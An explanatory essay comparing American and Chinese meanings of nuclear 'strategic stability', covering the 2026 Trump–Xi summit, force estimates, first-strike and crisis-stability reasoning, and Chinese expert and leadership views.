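# What the United States and China mean by strategic stability, and what follows for AI

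## The nuclear relationship behind the dispute

American and Chinese officials both use the term "strategic stability", which comes from nuclear strategy, but they mean different things by it. In the United States, it mostly means a condition between nuclear forces in which neither side gains by striking first or building more weapons. Chinese leaders usually mean that the whole relationship, political as well as military, is in good order.

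Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, and both governments endorsed "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compares the two official accounts. The White House fact sheet tied the phrase to "fairness and reciprocity" and listed aircraft orders, farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, explained it as competition within "proper limits" and respect for China's "core interests". Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, but the White House fact sheet did not mention it. Liu's comparison shows no mention in either account of the two countries' own nuclear arsenals, although the term "strategic stability" originated in discussions of nuclear weapons.

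Which kinds of AI competition count as dangerous depends on which meaning of strategic stability is used. In the nuclear sense, an AI system threatens stability if it helps one side find and destroy the other's missiles, or makes a false alarm more likely. In the wider sense, American limits on selling advanced chips to China can also threaten stability. The two governments could therefore sign the same statement about keeping AI competition stable while disagreeing about what threatens that stability.

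### The basic terms

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. It requires counterforce targeting, which means aiming at weapons and command systems rather than cities. American war plans have long included a counterforce task called damage limitation. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) describes it as preventing an enemy from retaliating effectively after an American first strike. NBC News reported in August 2026 that an unfinished Pentagon review of nuclear forces would give that task less weight.

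Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. It depends more on how many weapons would survive than on how many a country owns. An attacker might destroy six hundred warheads within an hour if they were all in a few known buildings, but a dozen on a submarine that nobody can find would survive. States protect their forces by putting missiles on submarines, moving them around on trucks, hiding them in tunnels, or building so many silos that an attacker needs hundreds of accurate warheads to hit them all. They also build early-warning systems so that they can fire before the incoming warheads land.

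Two countries are mutually vulnerable when each has a second-strike capability, meaning it can devastate the other in retaliation, and neither can take the other's away. A government can be in this position without acknowledging it, and Washington has traditionally turned down Chinese requests to acknowledge mutual vulnerability.

Missile defense uses interceptors, guided by radars and satellites, to try to destroy warheads in flight. An attacker can combine it with a first strike. For example, if a country had 100 missiles and an attacker destroyed 90 of them on the ground, a defense too weak to stop 100 missiles might stop the remaining ten. The smaller a country's arsenal, the more it has to worry about this combination.

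No first use is a pledge not to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. China made this pledge when it first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 and has repeated it since, but the United States has never made it.

### The two forces in 2026

China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal. New START, the US–Russian treaty that limited long-range weapons, provided some official data on American forces until it expired in February 2026. Outsiders therefore rely on satellite images, parades, budget papers and intelligence reports. The estimates below come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, and from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), including its table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational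 forces. An ICBM is a land-based missile of intercontinental range.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads | About 3,700, some 1,770 of them deployed | About 620, perhaps 34 of them deployed |
| Warheads for systems that can reach the other's homeland | About 3,500, some 1,670 of them deployed | About 410 for ICBMs, plus 72 for submarine missiles with a range of at least 9,000 km |
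| Delivery systems | 400 ICBMs; 14 submarines with room for 280 missiles; 65 nuclear-capable bombers | 475 ICBM launchers; 6 submarines with room for 72 missiles; 300 launchers for a regional missile; 20 bombers |
| Alert practice | Keeps missiles on high alert | Declares a "moderate" alert level; keeps most warheads in storage, away from the missiles |
| Declared policy | Reserves the option of using nuclear weapons first | Pledges no first use, and a force at the "minimum level" that its security requires |

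The figures in the second row had to be calculated. Nearly all American warheads are for bombers and missiles of intercontinental range, except about 200 bombs for shorter-range aircraft, half or more of them at bases in Europe. The Chinese figure, 410, is the sum of the warheads that Kristensen and colleagues assign to each type of ICBM. It excludes about 100 warheads for regional missiles and 20 for bombers, which lack intercontinental range. The part of the United States that China's submarine missiles can reach depends on where the submarine is when it fires.

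The Chinese figures are less certain than they appear in the table. The count of 410 warheads includes about 150 for the 320 silos that China has built in its northern deserts since 2020. The Pentagon believes that China has put missiles in more than 100 of these silos, but nobody outside China has publicly shown that any of those missiles carries a warhead. Kristensen and colleagues write that they can reproduce the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads from the forces they can observe only by assigning up to 160 to the silos. An estimate of 620 therefore depends partly on how many warheads China is assumed to have made for the silos.

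### How far the gap has narrowed

In 2010 the Pentagon disclosed that the American stockpile had stood at 5,113 warheads the previous September. A Federation of American Scientists overview from before China's buildup put the Chinese stockpile at some 200 warheads, and *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) gives about 290 for 2019. If China had around 250 in 2010, the United States led by roughly twenty to one. The ratio is now six to one, mostly because China's stockpile grew. If China had stayed at 250, American reductions would have lowered the ratio only to about fifteen to one.

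The number of Chinese warheads that can reach the United States has probably grown faster than China's total arsenal. According to Zhang, most of China's 290 warheads in 2019 were for missiles that could not reach the continental United States, so fewer than 145 could reach it. About 410 can today, subject to the caveat about the silos. China also has more ICBM launchers than either the United States or Russia, though many are empty and most of the loaded ones carry a single warhead.

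The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. That would take nearly 100 new warheads a year, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that China added only about 20 in 2025. The Pentagon has noted slower production but maintains that China is on track. It has also stopped repeating an earlier projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035, which would still be less than half the present American stockpile. Past forecasts give some reason for caution. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but a quarter of a century after 1994 the Pentagon still put the total in the low 200s.

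The United States could widen the gap with China in deployed warheads without building new ones. It holds about 1,930 usable warheads in storage, and each of its ICBMs carries one warhead, although half of them could carry up to three. Congress has paid for reopening missile tubes on submarines and has ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on the ICBMs. Analysts disagree about why China is expanding its arsenal, and the answer directly affects what each side calls destabilizing.

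### What China's pledge covers

China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and never to use or threaten to use them against states that have none. The government repeated this policy in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. It also promises to keep its nuclear force to a "minimum", but it has never defined how large that force may be, so this promise rules out very little.

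Doubts about the pledge mostly concern two situations. One is a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces, to which Chinese officials have privately said China reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons. The other is a losing war over Taiwan. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. Kristensen and colleagues report considerable discussion inside China about when the pledge applies, but little evidence that the government has departed from it.

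In a report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2026, China described three stages of nuclear readiness. Its forces normally keep a moderate level of alert. If China comes under nuclear threat, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, raises the alert level. If China suffers a nuclear attack, its forces strike back. This sequence assumes there will be time to take warheads out of storage and fit them to missiles, which is plausible if a nuclear attack would follow weeks of crisis. Kristensen and colleagues add that there is also a domestic reason to keep the warheads in storage, since Xi has purged the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, and seems unlikely to hand it warheads in normal times.

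Some of China's newer equipment and training suggests that it is preparing to react faster to an attack. The Pentagon says that China is moving toward what the Chinese military calls an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would fire after sensors detect an attack but before the attack arrives. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes. In an exercise in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. It is unclear from the published account whether the unit's missiles were nuclear.

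Launching on warning of a real attack would not break China's no-first-use pledge, since the other side would already have fired, but launching on a false alarm would be first use by mistake. The United States and Russia have run that risk for decades, and both insist that being able to fire before being hit is stabilizing.

### Who speaks for each side

On the American side, the president sets policy, and the White House publishes its account of what the leaders have agreed. Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, speak for the Pentagon on forces and war plans. The State Department handles arms control diplomacy. In February 2026, one of its undersecretaries accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test, which China denied. Congress funds the weapons and often wants more of them than the Pentagon does.

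These sources do not always agree. In August 2026 Colby said of the United States and China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". The Arms Control Association judged that he had come close to accepting mutual vulnerability. But he and Correll also confirmed that declared policy would not change, and a congressional staff member complained to NBC News that the review was inconsistent with Trump's own stated position. A remark by an undersecretary shows how part of the government is thinking, but it does not commit the president.

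In China, authority is more concentrated and the public record is thinner. Xi leads the party and chairs the Central Military Commission, so his statements carry more authority than anyone else's. The foreign ministry explains them to foreigners, while the defense ministry and government white papers restate nuclear policy in language that seldom changes. Military academies also publish textbooks, the best known being the *Science of Military Strategy*. The 2020 edition from the National Defense University teaches that strategic deterrence can, under certain conditions, achieve political goals directly. Such textbooks are better evidence of what officers learn than of what Xi has decided.

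Foreigners most often hear Chinese views from university and think-tank experts, who can unintentionally mislead them about what China means by strategic stability. According to Zhao's *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), many Chinese nuclear experts have largely accepted the Western sense of the term, a relationship of mutual vulnerability. China's political leaders have never accepted that meaning. They use the term for the overall relationship, and above all for American willingness to accept China's political system and respect its core interests.

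Zhao also finds that the experts have lost influence because policymaking under Xi has become more secretive, and that many did not foresee the silos. Shortly before foreign researchers found the silos in satellite images, senior Chinese specialists, some of them military, were arguing that the existing deterrent was largely credible. In May 2026 Semafor summarized a later essay in which Zhao added that many top officials also know little about the government's nuclear strategy. Much of this rests on one scholar's interpretation and on private conversations, which outsiders cannot check. But it fits what Wang Yi said publicly in May 2026, when he explained strategic stability much as Zhao says China's leaders understand it. Zhao found the term so confusing that he dropped it from his report, writing "nuclear stability" for the experts' meaning and "political stability" for the leaders'.

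## The American meaning: no reason to strike first or to build up

The American meaning of strategic stability grew out of a worry about surprise attack. Around 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling and other early writers on arms control argued that two countries could end up in a nuclear war that neither wanted. If each side's weapons could destroy the other's, the fear of being struck first would be a reason to strike. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, points out that Schelling never presented it as the only cause of nuclear war, or even the main one. The fear becomes dangerous once relations have broken down for some other reason.

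By the end of the Cold War, this idea had become part of official diplomacy. On June 1, 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union issued a joint statement on future arms talks (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). The statement comes close to a formal definition of strategic stability by listing how the two governments meant to achieve it. They would seek agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and set "an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses".

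They also agreed to reduce the number of warheads on each missile, and gave special attention to land-based missiles that carry several warheads for separate targets. To see why, suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 enemy silos, and the 1,000 warheads inside them, by firing only 20 missiles. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker can fire all 100 and destroy only 50 silos, which leaves it with no missiles and the other side with 50.

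Washington and Moscow still used the term this way ten years later. In the *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Principles of Strategic Stability* (2000), the two presidents agreed on "the need to maintain strategic nuclear stability" and called the capability for deterrence a key part of it.

### Crisis stability and arms race stability

American specialists usually divide strategic stability into two parts. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Arms race stability means that neither side has a reason to enlarge its forces in response to the other.

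Writers define crisis stability slightly differently. Acton speaks of crisis instability only when a country is tempted to use nuclear weapons because it fears that the other side is about to do so. Linton Brooks, a veteran American arms control negotiator, uses a broader definition in his contribution to Schoff and Li's *A Precarious Triangle* (2017), where crisis stability means that nobody gains by being the first to use military force of any kind. He calls the nuclear case "first strike stability".

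Acton also argues that crisis instability and arms race instability are the same problem on different timescales. A country that fears for its nuclear forces can fire them within minutes. Within hours or days it can put them on alert, as China did on October 18, 1969, when Defense Minister Lin Biao feared a Soviet nuclear attack. Within months it can move existing weapons. Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that American officials had studied a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the year before. Over several years, a country can build more weapons. Every step except firing can be purely defensive, but the other side may see it as preparation to attack.

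### A worked example

Suppose a government in a crisis must choose between striking now and waiting. If it strikes first, it suffers damage *a* from whatever weapons the other side has left. If it waits and the other side strikes, it suffers damage *b*. If neither side strikes, it suffers no damage. Let *p* be the government's estimate of the chance that the other side will strike. The expected damage from waiting is *p* × *b*, and the damage from striking is *a*, so striking looks better once *p* exceeds *a*/*b*.

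Suppose *b* is 100. If most of the other side's weapons would survive a first strike, *a* might be 90, and the government would have to be more than 90 percent sure of an attack before striking first looked better. If a first strike would destroy most of those weapons, *a* might be 40. The threshold then falls to 40 percent, so a government could have a reason to fire even if it thought an attack somewhat less likely than not.

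A government lowers its own *a* by acquiring the means to destroy the other side's weapons before launch, such as accurate missiles, nuclear or conventional, and sensors that can find mobile launchers. The other side can raise *a* again by putting its missiles on submarines or trucks. *b* depends partly on how exposed the government's own forces are. If they sit in a few silos or on a few runways, it could lose the ability to retaliate by waiting. A silo-based missile with many warheads lowers *a*, because it can destroy several enemy silos, and raises *b*, because it is a valuable target.

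Missile defense lowers both numbers, but it lowers *a* by a larger proportion. If each point of damage is one warhead that lands, then in the second case above, 40 warheads would land in retaliation for a first strike, and all 100 would land if the government waited and the other side attacked. A defense that can stop 30 warheads cuts *a* to 10 and *b* to 70, so the threshold drops from 40 percent to about 14 percent. Many American specialists have traditionally called missile defense destabilizing for this reason, even though its owner may want it only for protection.

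Both governments make this calculation, and each knows that the other does too. Suppose one has a threshold of 40 percent and puts the chance of an attack at 30 percent. The other drives its missiles out of their bases only to protect them. The first government mistakes this for preparation to attack and raises its estimate to 50 percent, so striking first now looks better than waiting. If its threshold were 90 percent, waiting would still look better despite the same mistake.

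The example allows only two choices, a large first strike or waiting, but a frightened government might instead fire one or two weapons to scare the other side into backing down. Acton considers that much more likely than an attempt to disarm the enemy. He wrote in 2013 that only Russia came close to having the ability to attempt a disarming strike against the United States. The example also leaves out panic, bad advice and poor communication. During the Cold War, analysts built far more elaborate models of the same kind, which simulated whole nuclear exchanges. Acton thinks these were useful for spotting vulnerable weapons, but they covered only the causes of war that analysts could easily quantify.

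The most important omission is politics. In the example, a government that waits loses nothing if the other side does not strike. But a government that is losing a conventional war may expect to lose territory, or power itself, if it does nothing. If that loss is *c*, and using nuclear weapons would prevent it, striking now looks better once *a* is less than *p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *c*. With *a* at 90, *b* at 100 and *c* at 50, the threshold for *p* falls from 90 percent to 80. If *c* is greater than 90, the government has a reason to use nuclear weapons even when it is certain that the other side will not. The usual American remedy, making weapons harder to destroy, does little to remove that reason.

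### The objection that opponents think differently

Some American strategists think this omission makes the whole approach a poor guide to policy. Payne and Dodge (2021) argued this in *The Strategic Stability Dialogue* as the Biden administration prepared for talks with Russia. Keith Payne is a former deputy assistant secretary of defense and co-founded the National Institute for Public Policy, where Michaela Dodge is a researcher.

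They trace the familiar model to an assumption they call "mirror-imaging". American theorists of the 1960s expected Soviet leaders to weigh risks much as they did, and to believe that only national survival was worth a nuclear war. If so, deterrence works predictably whenever each society is open to retaliation. Analysts can then sort weapons by their technical features, counting those that leave both societies vulnerable as stabilizing and those that might reduce the damage, such as missile defenses, as destabilizing. The same reasoning led many Americans to blame the arms race on their own country's programs, since they expected the Soviet Union to build only in response.

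Payne and Dodge reply that a weapon's effect depends on what its owner wants. A government that hopes to change borders may threaten to use a few nuclear weapons, or use them, because it believes Washington will back down. That government may be right to doubt an American threat of massive retaliation, because carrying it out could lead to the destruction of the United States. They conclude that the United States needs a wider range of nuclear options, and that some missile defense is "prudent and stabilizing" because it makes a threat to use a few nuclear weapons less useful.

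Their evidence is mostly about Russia. They ask how China's leaders would weigh nuclear risks over Taiwan, but offer little to answer the question. They also dismiss China's and Russia's use of the term "strategic stability" as lip service meant to soothe Western audiences. That assumes the speakers are using the term in its Western sense insincerely, but China's leaders may mean something else by it.

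Acton had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. In 1988 the strategists Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter rejected the idea that countries go to war mainly because they wrongly expect to be attacked. The scholar David Yost later added that Soviet leaders had never accepted mutual vulnerability as a goal, and kept building weapons in the 1970s long after they could retaliate against any attack. Acton agrees with most of these facts, but he denies that supporters of strategic stability ever claimed that weapons were the main cause of war, or that a country would stop building once its forces were safe. He thinks the fairer test is whether countries start to build when they fear for their forces, as the Soviet Union did after the crises of 1961 and 1962.

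He also thinks that an opponent who plans to fight and win a nuclear war makes crisis stability more important. Soviet planners were prepared to strike first if they thought an American attack was coming, so it was very important that they not expect one. The United States could help prevent that fear even if the two sides disagreed on theory. It put missiles on submarines, where they were hard to destroy and, until late in the Cold War, too inaccurate to threaten Soviet silos.

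This is a good answer to the charge of mirror-imaging, because an opponent need not share American values to fear losing its weapons. It does not address the danger that most worries Payne and Dodge, which is that a government might deliberately use a few nuclear weapons because it expects to gain from it. Acton treats that as a separate problem and accepts that the remedies for the two problems can conflict. For example, some strategists want American adversaries to fear a disarming strike because the fear might discourage them from making nuclear threats, but the same fear gives them a reason to fire early in a crisis. Acton favors a narrow definition because it makes this trade-off explicit. If "stability" covers every reason for using nuclear weapons, both sides of the argument can claim to favor it.

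### Three senses of the term

Narrow definitions have never had the field to themselves, even in Washington. Acton reports that Edward Warner, who represented the secretary of defense at the talks on New START, heard people use "strategic stability" in three ways:

1. Neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear forces.
2. Countries with nuclear weapons are not in armed conflict with one another.
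3. A region, or the whole world, enjoys peaceful and harmonious relations.

A relationship can be stable in one sense and not in another. If two countries fought a limited naval war but neither was tempted to use nuclear weapons, their relationship would be unstable only in the second sense. They could also trade heavily and hold friendly summits while one built the means to destroy the other's missiles.

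Acton finds the American government the most consistent of those that regularly use the term, and says that it usually means it in the first sense. Even so, American officials move between the three. The Obama administration's Nuclear Posture Review of 2010, a formal statement of nuclear policy, uses the words "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times in its main text without defining them. Most of the passages concern incentives to strike first, including one on the decision to leave only one warhead on each ICBM. Others are about nuclear weapons "promoting stability globally and in key regions", which is closer to the second or third sense. In *Stability by Any Other Name*, McDowell points to a still broader passage, in which alliances and "broad-based political relationships" are "the foundation of strategic stability and security". Wang Yi could have used much the same words about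 relations with Washington in 2026, although he would probably not have included America's alliances.

Broader definitions also have serious defenders in the United States. Brooks prefers to define strategic stability as a condition in which war of any kind between major powers is unlikely and countries generally follow rules. He reasons that a nuclear war would almost certainly grow out of a conventional one, so preventing nuclear war means preventing conventional war. But he concedes that this definition sets no obvious point at which a military activity becomes too minor to count, and that a loose enough definition would make strategic stability another name for foreign and military policy as a whole.

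### What American officials have meant toward China

The 2010 review was the first major attempt to apply the term to American policy toward China. It mentions China 36 times, according to the Asan Institute's *Defining Strategic Stability*, while the previous review, in 2002, barely mentioned it. The Obama administration committed itself to strategic stability with China and proposed a dialogue to "enhance confidence, improve transparency, and reduce mistrust". In a companion review of missile defense, it gave stability with China the same importance as stability with other major powers.

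It did not explain what the term meant for two countries with such unequal arsenals. Brooks recalls that Obama's officials had a detailed internal description of strategic stability, which guided their decisions to keep land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, and not to take missiles off alert. But they never formally defined the term as it applied to China, which left open whether Washington accepted mutual vulnerability. The Asan Institute found broad agreement among Chinese experts that the definition was incomplete.

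The first Trump administration used the term much less. McDowell counts six uses in the roughly 100 pages of its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, three of them in the executive summary. The administration's main concern was now limited nuclear use by an adversary, above all Russia, and its reasoning was close to that of Payne and Dodge. It wanted more low-yield weapons, arguing that they would "raise the nuclear threshold", as quoted in *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It also declared that the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States might use nuclear weapons could include major non-nuclear attacks. In McDowell's view, the administration risked crisis stability to strengthen deterrence.

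The Biden administration's review of late 2022 again discussed China, this time because of its growing arsenal. The administration warned that by the 2030s the United States would for the first time face two major nuclear powers as competitors, which would put new stresses on stability. It offered Beijing talks on crisis communication and reducing risks. Its concern with the number of weapons relates mainly to the arms race half of the American definition.

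There has been no formal Nuclear Posture Review since. Elbridge Colby told senators on March 3, 2026, that there would not be one, and called the declared policy of Trump's first term "very good", as Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports. The most recent official uses of "strategic stability" therefore come from broader documents on defense and foreign policy. In the National Security Strategy of late 2025, the White House wrote that ending the war in Ukraine would help restore strategic stability with Russia.

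The Pentagon, which the administration has renamed the Department of War, applied the term to China a few weeks later. In the *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), it promised wider contacts with the Chinese military, "with a focus on supporting strategic stability with Beijing" and on preventing incidents from escalating. It repeated the promise later but defined the term in neither place. In both passages, it also said it wanted respectful relations with China or a "decent peace" in the region. This suggests Warner's second sense, the avoidance of war, more than the balance between nuclear forces.

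The Pentagon discussed nuclear weapons elsewhere in the same strategy, under homeland defense, where it promised to modernize American nuclear forces and develop Golden Dome, a planned missile defense against "large missile barrages". It did not connect these plans to strategic stability, although the 1990 statement had made the relationship between offense and defense part of the definition. A Chinese reader could reasonably ask whether the United States still thought missile defense affected stability.

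The strategy was also unusually mild about China. In it, the Pentagon did not call China a strategic competitor or mention Taiwan, and it denied any wish to "strangle or humiliate" the country. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* links this restraint to the president's planned visit to Beijing, and notes that the first Trump administration had cut back the kind of military contacts now on offer. The timing is a reason not to read too much doctrine into the phrase "strategic stability." The Pentagon may have chosen it partly because it sounded reassuring and left Trump free to decide what it meant.

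The Pentagon began a less formal "nuclear strategy review" in 2026 instead of a posture review. Colby, who leads it, said in August that it would examine "rationally employable, limited options" that could keep a conflict from escalating out of control. The Arms Control Association takes this to mean more types of short-range, lower-yield weapons, and notes that neither Colby nor Admiral Correll said whether the long-range force would grow.

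If the review also gives less weight to damage limitation, as NBC News reported, it could make the relationship with China more stable in the narrow sense, because Chinese leaders would have less reason to expect an American first strike and less reason to build more missiles in response. In a later assessment, the Arms Control Association (2026) saw both a possible way to avoid a strategic arms race with China and a "stark shift" toward planning to fight with tactical nuclear weapons. Those weapons could reduce crisis stability even if they did not threaten China's ability to retaliate. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese commanders who expected the United States to use one early would have a reason to act first.

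## The Chinese meanings: a secure deterrent and a relationship in good order

Some Chinese specialists define strategic stability almost exactly as Americans do. One of them is Li Bin, a physicist who teaches international relations at Tsinghua University and joined China's delegation to the nuclear test ban negotiations in 1996. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, he divides China's security experts into "holistic" and "reductionist" schools and counts himself among the reductionists.

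### Two schools of experts

To the holistic school, strategic stability means comprehensive stability among nations, which depends on many factors, of which nuclear weapons are only one. Li's example is Men Honghua, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, who has written with colleagues about applying the approach to particular fields, including relations with the United States in the Asia-Pacific. The example of France supports this view. French submarines could destroy American cities, but nobody in Washington worries about it because the two countries are allies. If politics matters that much, two governments cannot solve a nuclear problem by discussing only nuclear weapons. Li suspects that this is why nuclear dialogues with Chinese experts often include general topics.

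The reductionists keep to the usual American meaning, crisis stability and arms race stability. Li counts himself among them, along with Lu Yin, a military scholar who has written a book on the subject. In Kim's *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2021), a collection of paired essays by American and Chinese experts, Li defends this definition as transparent, simple and practical. It also dates from a tense period of the Cold War and rests on worst-case assumptions, so it should still work when relations are bad. A definition that requires political trust is hardest to satisfy at those times, when two nuclear powers most need to talk.

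Li concedes that his school, the reductionists, has the narrower academic influence. Its members are mostly technical and military specialists who attend nuclear dialogues, while the holistic view is widespread among scholars of international relations and people who conduct foreign policy. Li gives the holistic view one paragraph and spends the rest of the essay on his own, so he is a better guide to the reductionist view than to the holistic one.

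Even the reductionists often disagree with Americans about what is destabilizing. Li argues that the growth of China's arsenal generally helps stability, because China's earlier force was so small that it might not have survived an attack. Many Americans see the same growth as the start of an arms race. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear policy, writes in his own essay for Kim that in the Chinese view, American actions have undermined stability and Chinese reactions have preserved it. Americans, he writes, think the relationship was stable until China began to change its forces.

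Roberts concludes that people exaggerate the difference between the two countries' concepts. Experts on both sides understand crisis stability and arms race stability, and Americans also think broadly about the risks of war, though they seldom call this strategic stability. He is persuasive about the experts, but they do not decide what the Chinese government means by the term.

### What China's leaders mean

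If Zhao is right that China's political leaders use the term for the overall relationship, their usage is much closer to Men's than to Li's. But most of Zhao's evidence is about what the leaders want from nuclear weapons, and he has to infer from it what they mean by stability.

Zhao begins with speeches by Chinese leaders. Mao Zedong said in 1964 that imperialist countries looked down on China because it had only grenades. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that China could not have been called a major power without nuclear weapons and satellites, and in 2016 Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of the country's great-power status. Zhao also cites Sun Mingfu, a professor at the missile force's command college, who reports that Xi told missile officers in 2012 that nuclear weapons had a constant role in political, diplomatic and military struggles. Zhao thinks it significant that Xi put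 politics first.

Military textbooks support the same reading. The 2013 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* distinguishes "dynamic deterrence" in wartime from "static deterrence" in peacetime, which uses a country's overall strength to maintain a long-term balance with an enemy. Zhao finds another clue in how the government responded when foreign researchers discovered the silos. State media dismissed the silos as windmills. If American military advances had been the main reason for the buildup, he argues, Beijing would have said so to put pressure on Washington. This is suggestive, but a government might also keep quiet about a purely defensive buildup to gain time to finish it.

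Zhao's most direct evidence about strategic stability itself is that senior Chinese officials have increasingly hinted that talks on the wider political relationship must come before talks on nuclear weapons. These hints are open to interpretation, and Zhao varies the strength of his claim. He writes in his introduction that China's leaders have "never accepted" the Western definition, but later that they do "not necessarily" accept it.

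Zhao describes senior specialists who thought China's existing deterrent largely credible. But CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a survey of Chinese writings from 2017 to 2022, found many authors worried that new military technology was undermining strategic stability and making a small deterrent fragile. The two findings may reflect different groups of writers. Either way, some Chinese authors gave reasons for a stronger force in the narrow, nuclear terms that Zhao associates with experts.

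The best evidence for Zhao's view of the leaders is the joint statement on global strategic stability that Xi signed with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in June 2016. In the Chinese text (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *中华人民共和国主席和俄罗斯联邦总统关于加强全球战略稳定的联合声明*, 2016), the presidents wrote that the international community habitually treats strategic stability, *zhanlüe wending* (战略稳定), as a purely military concept about nuclear weapons, and that this misses the breadth of modern strategic problems. They proposed to define it as a state of international relations with a political side and a military side.

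On the political side, countries would follow the United Nations Charter's rules on force and coercion, respect one another's legitimate rights in resolving conflicts, and stay out of one another's politics. On the military side, every country would keep its forces to the minimum its security requires. It would also avoid any buildup or alliance that others might see as a threat to their security and feel forced to counter.

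The state newspaper China Daily's vocabulary column *全球战略稳定(quánqiú zhànlüè wěndìng)* (2016) told readers that the statement had called the nuclear concept "outdated". The presidents had only called the nuclear meaning too narrow, and most of their specific complaints were still about weapons. It is also hard to know how much of the definition was originally Chinese, because the two governments negotiated the text.

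If Zhao is right, Xi values nuclear stability mainly as a means to political stability. In his account, Chinese leaders believe a larger arsenal will make Washington more respectful and more willing to coexist with Communist Party rule. They could therefore regard their buildup as stabilizing even if it caused the United States to build more weapons. Zhao notes that Chinese officials have never explained how a larger arsenal would have this effect outside military matters. The Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons than China has now, and they did not protect it from sanctions or political pressure.

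### Deterrence, arms races and absolute security

Other Chinese security terms cause trouble in translation. In 2015, the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty published a glossary under China's leadership, but it mostly covers technical vocabulary. At a Washington event in May 2016, reported by The Diplomat, Li discussed several important general terms that the glossary leaves out.

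The usual Chinese translation of "deterrence" is *weishe* (威慑), but in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* (2015), Li explains that *weishe* actually means coercion. American theorists distinguish deterrence, a threat meant to stop an adversary from acting, from compellence, a threat meant to make it act. They usually call a threat deterrence if it protects the status quo. Li objects that in a small conflict it is often impossible to say who changed the status quo first. For example, a country might launch a conventional attack and then rely on its nuclear weapons to discourage a counterattack. Those weapons deter the counterattack, but they also help an aggressor keep what it has taken.

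This affects what each side considers destabilizing. American officials see the option of using nuclear weapons first as a way to protect allies from a conventional attack. Li thinks this option could encourage conventional aggression, and that nuclear weapons are much less coercive when their only purpose is to respond to a nuclear attack. The Chinese government accordingly criticizes deterrence based on first use, while describing its own nuclear force as a deterrent against nuclear attacks and threats.

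Li also says that China keeps nuclear weapons separate from conventional conflicts, but Chinese military writers have not always done so. Zhao cites texts disclosed in the mid-2000s that discuss threatening nuclear use in response to major conventional attacks. Chinese officers called this "lowering the nuclear coercion threshold". The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* also asserts a right to use "strategic deterrence", a term that covers more than nuclear weapons, when someone challenges China's national unity or threatens its development. Some of this would be compellence by Li's reasoning.

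The term "arms race", or *junbei jingsai* (军备竞赛), also causes confusion. Li writes that Americans usually use it to mean a security dilemma, in which each side builds weapons because it fears the other. Chinese speakers, he writes, always mean a race for hegemony, in which each side wants to lead the world and cannot accept that anyone else has a larger arsenal. He says this is how they see the Cold War race between Washington and Moscow.

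Li says that when China promises never to join an arms race, it means it will not seek a huge arsenal for global dominance. It could still add missiles, for example if American missile defenses weakened its ability to retaliate, without breaking the promise as it understands it. This helps explain how the government could repeat the promise in 2025 after more than doubling its stockpile in six years. An American official who took "arms race" in the usual American sense would probably think the promise false.

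Li wrote this in 2015, when he expected at most a moderate increase and thought cheaper countermeasures might make even that unnecessary. If Zhao is right that Xi wants a larger arsenal partly to change how Washington treats China, the security dilemma no longer fully explains the buildup. China could be seeking influence as well as safety, without trying to match the American arsenal.

American and Chinese analysts also assess danger differently. In Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), Li writes that American analysts usually start with an enemy and ask whether it has the ability and the intention to do harm. Chinese analysts, he writes, more often start with a situation that leaves China vulnerable, which they call a security challenge. The cause may be foreign, domestic or both. In a defense white paper covering 2008, the Chinese government listed American arms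 sales to Taiwan, separatist movements and the technological lead of developed countries among the challenges.

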